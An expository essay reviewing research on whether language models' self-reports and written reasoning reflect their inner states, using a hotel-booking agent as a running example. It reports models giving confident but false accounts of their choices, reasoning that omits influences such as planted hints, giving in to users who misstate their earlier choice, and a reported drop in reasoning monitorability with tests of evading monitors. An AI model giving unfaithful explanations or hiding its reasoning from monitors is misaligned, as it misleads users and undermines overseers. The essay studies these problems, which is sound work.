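Researchers can't tell from an ordinary conversation whether a model's report follows its inner state or the written record. After a model books hotel A, its activations favour hotel A and the transcript contains the words "Hotel A", so an explanation that fits one also fits the other. Researchers have to make the two differ, either by changing the activations and keeping the text the same, or by changing the text and keeping the earlier activations.

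With the toy reporters, overwriting the printed choice changes only the onlooker's sentence, while swapping the weights but keeping the printed choice at A changes only the weight-reader's sentence.

### Planting a concept in the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the activations of Claude models, which his employer, Anthropic, develops. He says a report demonstrates introspective awareness only if it meets the criteria of accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

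A description is accurate if it is correct, and grounded if it depends on the state it describes. The reciter's sentence is accurate but not grounded. A description is internal if the state influences it inside the network rather than through words the model has already written. This requirement rules out the onlooker, who relies on those words.

Metacognitive representation is harder to establish. Lindsey requires the network to represent the fact that it is in a certain state and to derive its report from that representation. Suppose a researcher stimulates activations that push a model towards the word "love", and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the network did not represent itself as thinking about love before it produced the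 word. Lindsey accepts that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of such representation.

His main method is a form of steering called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then gave the model a prompt explaining that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it processed the question and generated its answer. The text was the same with or without an injection, so it gave the model no information about which kind of trial it was in.

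A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one.

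Perhaps the injected vector only makes a model more likely to talk about bread, and the model claims to detect a thought because that is the easiest way to bring bread up. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", so the injection had affected its words without changing its report about itself. When the prompt only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. Even successful answers contained details that nobody could verify, such as a claim that the thought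 felt artificially placed.

### Did you mean to say that?

In another experiment, closer to the traveller's question, Lindsey asked models about something they had apparently just done. Developers can write part of a model's side of a conversation, which they call prefilling. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the answer with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

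An onlooker could give the same answer, because "bread" is a strange reply to a sentence about something else. So Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at the positions of the original sentence, before the forced word. The model then claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread". In tests with 50 pairs of sentences and words, the vector for an unrelated word had less effect. Injecting the matching vector later, when the model was asked whether the word was an accident, didn't produce a similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, though many other models showed it to some degree.

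The transcript contained the same sentence, the same "bread" and the same question in every condition, so the change in the answer came from the activations. The timing indicates that the activations before the word made the difference. The model's report about whether an output was its own therefore showed the kind of dependence that the sceptic's first premise requires.

However, the new answers were false. The researcher had inserted "bread" into the model's response, and the model then invented a reason why the word had occurred to it. Its answer seems to depend on whether the word matches what the network had represented beforehand, not on whether those representations produced the word. In normal use, these two conditions usually hold together, because the network's own scores determine which words are likely. One can hold without the other when someone edits the transcript or when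 sampling picks an unlikely word.

Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge whether a word was its own. It could use the sentence to work out again what it would have said, or consult the prediction it had already computed. He thinks the results favour the second, at least in Opus 4 and 4.1. But a vector injected at the sentence's positions could also change how the model interprets the sentence, so that "bread" seems a natural reply when the model works out its answer again. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy the sentence word for word, which shows that the injection hadn't simply overwritten the text, but not that the model consulted an earlier intention.

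Injection worked best here at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, and had no effect at the layer that had worked best for detecting concepts. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of self-report. A model that can detect whether it meant to say "Hotel A" might therefore be unable to detect whether it chose the hotel because it was quiet.

### Does the model know what it has detected?

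Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They left out garbled and irrelevant answers. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect an injection 53.9% of the time and Llama 31.7%. Neither model claimed a detection in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%.

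Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, and they weren't related in meaning to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models can detect that something odd has happened, but not what it was. On their account, the models often name the right concept only because the vector is still active, which makes them more likely to output the word for that concept.

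Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers stopped injecting the vector before the model began its answer, the model named the right concept much less often. Writing the concept's word into the model's side of the conversation beforehand helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Qwen's largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people get a real signal that something has happened but invent the account of what it was.

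If models reported their choices this way, their reports would be of little use to the traveller. "Because it was quieter" gives a specific reason, and a detector that registers only that something is unusual can't tell whether the reason was quiet or price.

Lindsey's experiment with forced words is some evidence against such a general conclusion, because the matching vector changed the answer more than an unrelated one did. But that task only requires a model to match a word on the page to an earlier state, which may be easier than naming the state. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* describes a similar matching test on 14 open models. For example, the test injected the vector for either "oceans" or something very different, such as "masquerades", then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought about oceans. No model said "yes" significantly more readily when the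 concepts matched. The results may differ because the models differ, or because models can't use the mechanism for recognising their own words to answer questions about injected thoughts.

### A bias towards "yes"

Injecting a vector might also make a model more willing to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?* objects that this control could miss such a bias, because a model may be much more certain about some questions than others.

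If "no" scores *d* higher than "yes", and those are the only two options, the probability of "yes" at a temperature of 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(*d*)). Suppose an injection reduces this lead by 3. On a question like "Is the Earth flat?", the lead might fall from 10 to 7. The probability of "yes" then rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, and the model still almost always answers "no". On the question about injected thoughts, the lead might fall from 2 to −1, so the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 73%. The same shift in scores therefore changes the model's usual answer only on the second question.

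The post therefore compares the scores instead of the answers. On average, injections moved the models towards "yes" about equally on the detection question and on the factual ones, with a difference of 0.013 and a confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. Individual models varied widely. In the smallest Qwen model tested, the detection score moved by 4.14 more than the factual scores, while in another Qwen model it moved by 2.83 less. The post suggests that injections make models less certain of their answers in general, which looks like detection when the usual answer is "no".

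Lederman and Mahowald found the reverse on simple factual questions, where injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no". But they found a bias toward "yes" on questions worded more like the original prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had. Even at one of the layers where this bias was low, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The raw detection rates therefore overstate how well the model detects injections. But at the low-bias layers it claimed injected thoughts of its own more often than it made any of these other claims, so the researchers conclude that some real detection remains.

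### An odd prompt or an odd state?

Singh and colleagues ask what a model is detecting when its report is correct. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual in every trial where somebody has altered the activations, and in no others. A model that can detect only that its state is unusual will therefore still appear to detect that somebody altered it.

Singh and colleagues separated the inner state from the written record by adding trials in which they left the activations unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms on normal trials, but both often classified the obsessive prompts as injected thoughts. When asked to choose among an altered prompt, altered activations and no alteration, Llama performed near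 chance and Qwen tended to choose no alteration.

Singh and colleagues also show why it is important to keep the text constant. In an earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, models saw sentences with labels derived from their own activations and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well on one version of the task, so success on that version doesn't require access to the activations. On another version, they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

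Concept injection avoids this problem and provides privileged access, because the text contains no evidence of the injection. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires *second-order computation*, meaning that the network must represent something about its own representations. Judging whether a film review is positive uses the network's hidden states, but nobody would call it introspection. Similarly, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever their total size exceeded some threshold. Its reports would often be right and would depend on its internal state, but the program would not need to represent that state as its own.

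This second requirement is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion, and no experiment has shown that a model meets it. Singh and colleagues concede that even a model that passed their three-way test might not meet it. But the sceptic's first premise requires only dependence, and the weight-reader's report has that dependence even though the program doesn't represent itself as having weights.

The confusion between prompts and injections is more relevant to the traveller. Suppose the prompt mentions noise repeatedly because the traveller has complained about a previous hotel, but the model picks A because it is at the top of the list. Quiet would be prominent in the activations even though it did not affect the choice. A model that reports whatever is prominent would still report that it picked A "because it was quieter". That report would depend on an internal state, but not on the one that caused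 the choice.

### Finding the parts that produce the report

Studying the network's components could settle some of these disputes. In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested three smaller open models on a stricter task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on.

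The models identified the correct position out of ten in 44% to 66% of the trials with an injection, averaged over several ways of labelling the words. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain this, because the models had to pick a position instead of answering yes or no. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers wrote the concept's word into the list instead of injecting its vector, so the word alone didn't produce the effect.

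They then looked for the attention heads responsible, the separate units in each layer that carry out attention. In each model they found 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers, which influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer, which help select the position. To separate the two roles, they took a run without an injection and overwrote the outputs of both sets of heads. The gate heads got outputs saved from a run where the injection was at, say, the third word, while the router heads got outputs saved from a run where it was at the seventh. The models then named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. When the researchers instead reset only the gate heads in a run with an injection, the model was much more likely to answer "none".

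The reported position therefore depends on particular internal components that carry information about the position. This is direct evidence of grounding. It also shows that the models can locate the anomaly, whereas Lederman and Mahowald describe them as detecting only that there is one. But the task doesn't require the models to identify the anomaly, so the result doesn't test the claim about content.

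In reply to the objection that models only detect anomalies, Zou and colleagues also argue that detecting an anomaly inside oneself *is* introspection if the report is grounded, internal, and not just a direct translation of the anomaly into words. Whether Singh and colleagues should accept this depends on how strictly one defines introspection. Two sets of heads with different roles don't amount to a representation of the model's own state. Detection is also imperfect. With one set of labels, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. The researchers had also selected the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary tests, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept would be lower.

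All the detection experiments share a limitation as evidence about reports of choices. An injected vector is foreign to the computation around it, and a network may be able to register that it doesn't fit. A preference for quiet that arises normally from the listings does fit, so an anomaly detector wouldn't detect it. Whether a model can report an ordinary state depends partly on which of its representations it can put into words. Zou and colleagues credit Wes Gurnee and colleagues with studying that question in July 2026. If the model can't put the state behind a booking into words, its explanation must come from somewhere else, such as the transcript.

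### Changing the record of a choice

In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran the reverse experiment on people. They asked participants to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants detected only 13% of the swaps at the time. They gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. The psychologists called this *choice blindness*. In later work on moral and political attitudes, people detected between a third and a half of the swaps.

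Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of answers written by AI systems, as paid annotators do when companies train models on human preferences. After some choices, Wu showed people the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. People detected only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that linked the name to Venus. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, the person praised it for being specific and accurate.

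Some people who hadn't reported a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original answer rather than the false record. Wu interprets these reasons as a sign of implicit memory. So a person's explanation can draw on the record, on what remains of the original state, or on both.

Wu then tested fifteen language models from eight providers. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. The next message calmly congratulated the model on choosing the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine of the models went along with the mistake in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

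In a second version, the models gave the letter of their choice without any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six models detected nearly every false choice with or without their earlier reasoning. Wu concludes that some models compare the new message with the text of their earlier argument, while others reread the two answers and work out their preference again.

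Neither result is much evidence about access to an inner state. A model that objects could have read its earlier "B" in the transcript, which the researcher hadn't altered. DeepSeek-R1 also had its letter in the transcript when it accepted the wrong choice, so it may have noticed the error and deferred to the user. Another of Wu's conditions supports this possibility, because it shows that a model can abandon its earlier choice even with full access to it. When the message named the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind, the thirteen models with a clean version of this test gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

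The human experiment altered the evidence of the choice. For a language model, the closest equivalent is to replace the answer in its earlier turn, as Lindsey did with "bread". In the travel agent case, a researcher could let the model choose Hotel A, change its answer in the transcript to "Hotel B", and ask why it chose that hotel. A model that defends B as cheaper is following the record. If it replies that it had meant to pick A, that reply might come from its earlier activations, or from an inference that A is the more sensible choice given the listings. To tell these apart, the researcher would also have to change the activations.

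### Choices that nobody made

A transcript can also refer to a choice that was never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026), Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options. He told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which option they had chosen.

| What the transcript contained | What the models later reported |
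|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly, and "DONE" | Answers spread across the ten options |
| A statement that the secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| A choice that sampling had produced earlier | The same choice in about 99% of cases |

In the first row, every run had the same text up to "DONE", which the researcher's software had written, so the activations were the same too. Any secret choice in the network would have been the same in every run, so the different answers could not all have been reports of it. The differences arose only when the software sampled an answer to the later question. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating such an answer as evidence of an earlier choice.

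This argument doesn't rule out that the network favoured an option before the question, perhaps 7 in every run. But a preference that still results in ten different answers isn't a decision, and the question itself changes the activations before the model replies.

The mistake can affect research. When another team asked a model about its secret choice at several points in a game, the answers changed, and the team inferred that the model's beliefs had drifted. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice existed, and they almost disappeared when the prompt stated a choice.

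He also asked for the value of the established option rather than its number, and both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. This shows that they can keep track of a secret in their context, but not that they can remember a private decision, because they could read the secret in the prompt.

Shkolnikov then asked the models to explain their choices, using a sentence that began "I chose index N because". The explanations followed whichever option sampling had produced. When the prompt stated a choice and a reason for it (that the option was even-numbered), the models gave that reason. The report has a single author, and it gives no percentage for the explanations, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

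Suppose sampling picks 3 in one run and 7 in another, and the model gives a sensible reason each time. The runs were identical until the draw, so neither reason can explain why the model picked one number rather than the other. A reason could still correctly explain why an option was likely. If a model favours 7 because people often think it looks random, "I chose 7 because it seemed random" describes something that raised the chance of 7. Similarly, quiet may have made hotel A likely, but if sampling could also have picked B, the random draw determined which explanation the traveller received.

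### "I had already decided"

If the travel agent adds "I had already decided on A before I answered", it makes a claim about its earlier state. Suppose the toy chooser samples at a temperature of 0.1 and then prints this sentence with the name of whichever hotel it picked. In 100 runs on the original listings, it would name A about 80 times and B about 20 times. All 100 runs had the same scores before the draw, so at least 20 of the claims must be false. It is more natural to regard all 100 as false, since the scores allowed either hotel to be picked.

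The claim fails even with a fixed seed. The seed determines the outcome in advance, but the network computes its probabilities without using the seed, so nothing in the activations could have identified which hotel the draw would select.

The model's claim that "I had already decided" could be true if its activations gave hotel A a probability of 99.9% before it began its answer. A researcher can check by stopping the run just before the model names a hotel and reading the probabilities, or by restarting it from that point with many different seeds. The traveller can't check this because they have only the reply. If the model is as likely to make the claim when the probabilities were close as when one hotel was nearly certain, the claim is no evidence of an earlier decision, even when it is true.

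Models might do better than this. In Lindsey's tests, a researcher forced a word on the model, and the activations before that word influenced whether the model accepted it as intended. Similar models might therefore deny intending to pick a hotel that was sampled despite its low probability. But Lindsey didn't test this case, and his models' answers were sometimes wrong.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they name a hotel, which gives a decision more time to form and more text to leave a trace in. Researchers can sometimes detect the eventual choice in the activations before the model has written any reasoning. The report "I had already decided" might then be accurate, and the written comparison of quiet and price might not have produced the choice.

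## Does written deliberation produce the choice?

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. An AI travel agent might write several paragraphs weighing the quiet street against the $50 difference in price, pick hotel A, and later tell the traveller, "I thought it over and then chose." The transcript shows that the reasoning came before the answer. But the agent's statement also implies that the reasoning influenced the choice, and the order alone can't establish that.

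### Two paths to an answer

The listings can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer. They can also affect the answer directly, because attention lets the network use the listings again when it writes "Hotel A", regardless of the reasoning. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats the instruction, the reasoning and the answer as variables in a causal graph, and intervenes on them to find which affect the answer.

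A mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) explains that mediation analysis splits the total effect into an indirect part, which passes through the mediator, and a direct part, which doesn't. Suppose a model picks listing A in 90% of runs when A is on a quiet street and in 20% when A is on a busy road. The total effect is 70 percentage points. A researcher then keeps the quiet-street listing but replaces the model's written reasoning with the reasoning it wrote when A was on a busy road. If the model picks A in 30% of these runs, 60 points of the effect passed through the written reasoning and 10 didn't.

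Editing the text this way changes only the words, so any change in the answer must come from them. But the new text may contradict the listing, and the model may react to the contradiction. Steering avoids this problem, but it can affect the answer either directly or by changing what the model writes. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher would have to steer the model while keeping its original written reasoning in place.

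### Predicting the choice before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning models decide before they think. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B deciding whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service. The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which include requests that the available tools can't meet.

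A linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a weighted sum of activations, was trained to predict whether the model would call a tool, using the model's state just before the first word of reasoning. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

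To test whether this signal affects the decision, they steered the models with the average difference in activations between the two kinds of case. The table gives the share of decisions that the strongest steering reversed, with 100 test cases for each figure.

| | Qwen3-4B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, steered away from a tool call | 49% | 11% |
| When2Call, steered towards a tool call | 62% | 21% |
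| BFCL, steered away from a tool call | 26% | 58% |
| BFCL, steered towards a tool call | 53% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

The reasoning often defended the new decision. When a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it decided in its reasoning to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning and agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen had invented a fact, a default value or a wish of the user's. When steering prevented a tool call on the same benchmark, Qwen more often just hesitated at length.

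Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation. But they steered the models throughout the reasoning and the answer, so the invented reasons may have helped to produce the tool call. One of their results suggests this. With reasoning switched off, the same steering reversed only 18% to 29% of Qwen's decisions, compared with 26% to 62% with it on. If the reasoning had merely decorated a decision already made, switching it off shouldn't have weakened the steering. (A longer text also gives the steering more steps to act on, which may account for some of the difference.)

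Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar early signals in five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models without special training in reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, social behaviour, sports and simple logic. By the same measure, probes scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Written reasoning helped most on logic, where the answers were hardest to predict in advance. For example, it raised the largest Gemma model's accuracy on logic questions from 65% to 90%.

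Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards wrong answers. Strong steering in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, and a model that guesses between two options will change about half its answers, so they also steered the models equally hard in random directions as a baseline. Steering along the probe's direction reversed more answers than the baseline in every case, and by a wide margin in the larger models.

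The reasoning behind the wrong answers failed in two main ways. Sometimes the model supported its answer with a falsehood, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, using the word for the flaw in the argument rather than for its origin. In other cases, which they call *non-entailment*, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In a sample of 200 responses, a judging model classified 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both.

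A falsehood that supports the answer may have led the model to that answer, or may justify an answer that was already fixed. Non-entailment, where the text argues for the other answer, is better evidence that something other than the text produced the choice. But Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, which may have pushed it directly towards the wrong option.

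When they tried the method on GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline. They suggest that such models depend more on what they write. But Esakkiraja's models were also trained to reason, and steering reversed many of their decisions, so training alone can't explain the difference.

### An early leaning may not be a decision

A probe can predict a model's choice by detecting something that influences the choice, rather than the decision itself. Whether a model should call a tool depends largely on whether a suitable one exists, so a probe that detects "no suitable tool" will predict the decision well. Cox and colleagues likewise think their probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible", rather than a specific answer. In the hotel example, a probe that detects A's quiet street might predict the choice of A before the model has weighed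 quiet against price.

Being able to predict a choice also doesn't make the steps that lead to it pointless. Someone could predict the toy chooser's pick from the listings and weights, but the program still has to compute the scores to choose.

Early leanings can also change. In Esakkiraja's study, the decision the probe detected before the reasoning matched the one it detected at the end just over 80% of the time. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives a small example of a leaning that models sometimes overcome. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and letting it reason at length hardly helped.

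Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen stated its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. Those 15 included five of the six runs in which Qwen then recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking was the default and that reasoning occasionally overrode it late. But the oracle may have been wrong about those five runs, since Qwen was about to write the opposite. The oracle's answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Jo's study used one model and one question to reproduce an error that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made, so it isn't a replication of Cox's steering results.

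*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a hidden state or the text drives the answer. Researchers corrupt the text while preserving the state, then remove the state while preserving the text, and compare how much each change harms the answer. On ordinary tasks, the results for Qwen3-8B favoured the hidden state.

### When the answer settles

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to identify the eventual answers of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at each point in the models' reasoning. Their three methods were to use a probe, to interrupt the model and force it to answer, and to ask another model whether the text so far had reached a conclusion.

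On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before a reader could tell the conclusion from the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe improved and how fast the reader of the text did. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

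Signs of second thoughts, such as backtracking, appeared about twice as often per step when the probe's confidence was not high throughout, which suggests that these signs reflect real uncertainty. But the researchers found no consistent order between a change of mind in the text and a change in the probe's prediction.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave three models problems in mathematics, logic and science, cut off their reasoning after each sentence and forced an answer. In most cases, the model went from no settled answer to its final one over a single sentence. They call this point the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

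They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. The earlier text clearly affected the answer, although the comparison isn't quite even, because they removed everything after the boundary in the first test but left the earlier reasoning intact in the second.

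Boppana and colleagues found that early commitment depends on task difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that it depends more on model family. The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of problems. Scalena and colleagues left out every problem that a model could solve without reasoning, which excluded the cases where difficulty should matter most. Difficulty also varies by model. On the same MMLU questions, Boppana's probes detected the answer later in smaller models. The results are compatible if difficulty largely determines whether a model needs to reason at all, and the model's tendencies determine how long it keeps writing after settling on an answer.

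Some tasks need written steps. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, tested models without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions. They measured each task by how long it takes a person, then estimated the task length at which a model is right half the time. For GPT-5.5 that length was just over three minutes, and the figure has doubled roughly every year. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such a limit. When each step of a task needs the result of the one before, a single forward pass can do only a limited amount of the work, and no method of training can compress the whole chain into a few tokens. Padding the text with meaningless tokens doesn't help.

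A person can choose between two hotels based on quiet and price in well under three minutes, so a capable model may not need to write anything down. The model is more likely to need written reasoning to plan a trip through eight cities, where each booking limits the next.

### Idle, redundant and needed reasoning

The reasoning may have influenced the answer even if deleting it leaves the answer the same. We also have to ask whether different reasoning would have changed the answer.

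- **Idle** reasoning makes no difference. The model would have picked A with no reasoning, or with reasoning that favoured B.
- **Redundant** reasoning isn't required for the answer, but could have changed it. The model would have picked A with no reasoning, but B if the reasoning had favoured B.
- **Needed** reasoning is required. Without it, the model would not have reached the same answer.

Cox and colleagues ran both tests on 50 correct answers for each model and task. They replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and separately replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the wrong answer. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B on three tasks.

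| Task | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning | Most of the reasoning was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 0% | 18% | Idle |
| Anachronisms | 2% | 70% | Redundant |
| Sports | 52% | 54% | Needed in about half the cases |

On anachronisms, the model rarely needed its reasoning to reach its answer, but a misleading argument usually changed that answer. Cox and colleagues describe the answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model has an answer early but an argument can still change it.

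At least some of the text after the boundary was redundant but could still affect the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered half the numbers in that text, 28% of the answers changed. Similarly, a model that rechecks its arithmetic and finds no mistake will keep the answer it would have given without checking, but it might have changed the answer if it had found one. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, which suggests that they have no effect, but also warn against concluding that they are useless.

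Deleting the reasoning also can't show which path produced the answer on the original run. The reasoning may have produced it even though the direct path would have given the same answer without it, which is another case of preemption. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that certain internal features had similar effects on the answer whether or not the model reasoned first, which is some evidence that both paths can work.

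Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested whether written reasoning influences a model's output by replacing the activations at the reasoning tokens and comparing the damage with that from replacing matched activations elsewhere. In some cases the reasoning tokens had hardly any more influence than the matched activations, even though the text was plausible. Their influence tended to be stronger in models trained for reasoning than in larger models without that training.

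If the travel agent's reasoning was idle, "I thought it over and then chose" is misleading, because the thinking could not have affected the choice. If the reasoning was redundant, a more accurate report might be "I leaned towards A, and nothing I considered changed that." This still describes a kind of deliberation, since the agent might have found a hidden fee on A and picked B.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

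Written reasoning can produce a choice and still omit something that influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into benchmark questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Later papers give different figures for how often the models did so, 25% to 39% in Jo and less than 20% in Cox and colleagues, but by either figure the models usually left the hint out.

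Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced this pattern in three small models. Some prompts included a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and others had hints in their formatting or metadata. When a hint changed the answer, it was missing from the reasoning at least 80% of the time.

They argue that omitting the hint doesn't show that the reasoning was irrelevant. In many of their tests, deleting reasoning that didn't mention the hint changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one case 60%. They also found, using mediation analysis, that part of a hint's effect could pass through reasoning that never mentioned it.

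They suggest that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than false, since no short text could list every influence on a network. When they sampled 16 responses to the same question with the professor's hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint reached almost 90% for one model, though a traveller normally sees only one explanation. Taking more samples hardly helped for hints in the formatting or metadata.

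Something similar could happen with the hotels if the model considers A first because it is at the top of the list, dwells on its quiet street, and picks A as a result. Every sentence of the reasoning might be true, and the model might not have picked A without it. But if the list had been in the opposite order, the model might have dwelt on B's low price and picked B. It would be true that the model thought the choice over, but the explanation "because it was quieter" would omit the effect of the list order on what the model focused on. The traveller could discover that effect by reversing the list, but not by reading the reasoning more carefully.

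Models' written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. OpenAI adds that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often Astra's ordinary reasoning omits what influenced its choices.

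Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can run the same layers several times before producing a token. The safety experts it quotes worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. With more computation before each token, a model could solve some problems in its activations that it now has to work out in writing. If it then said it had thought a choice over, that might be true even though the transcript contained little of the thinking. Researchers would have to look for the rest inside the network.
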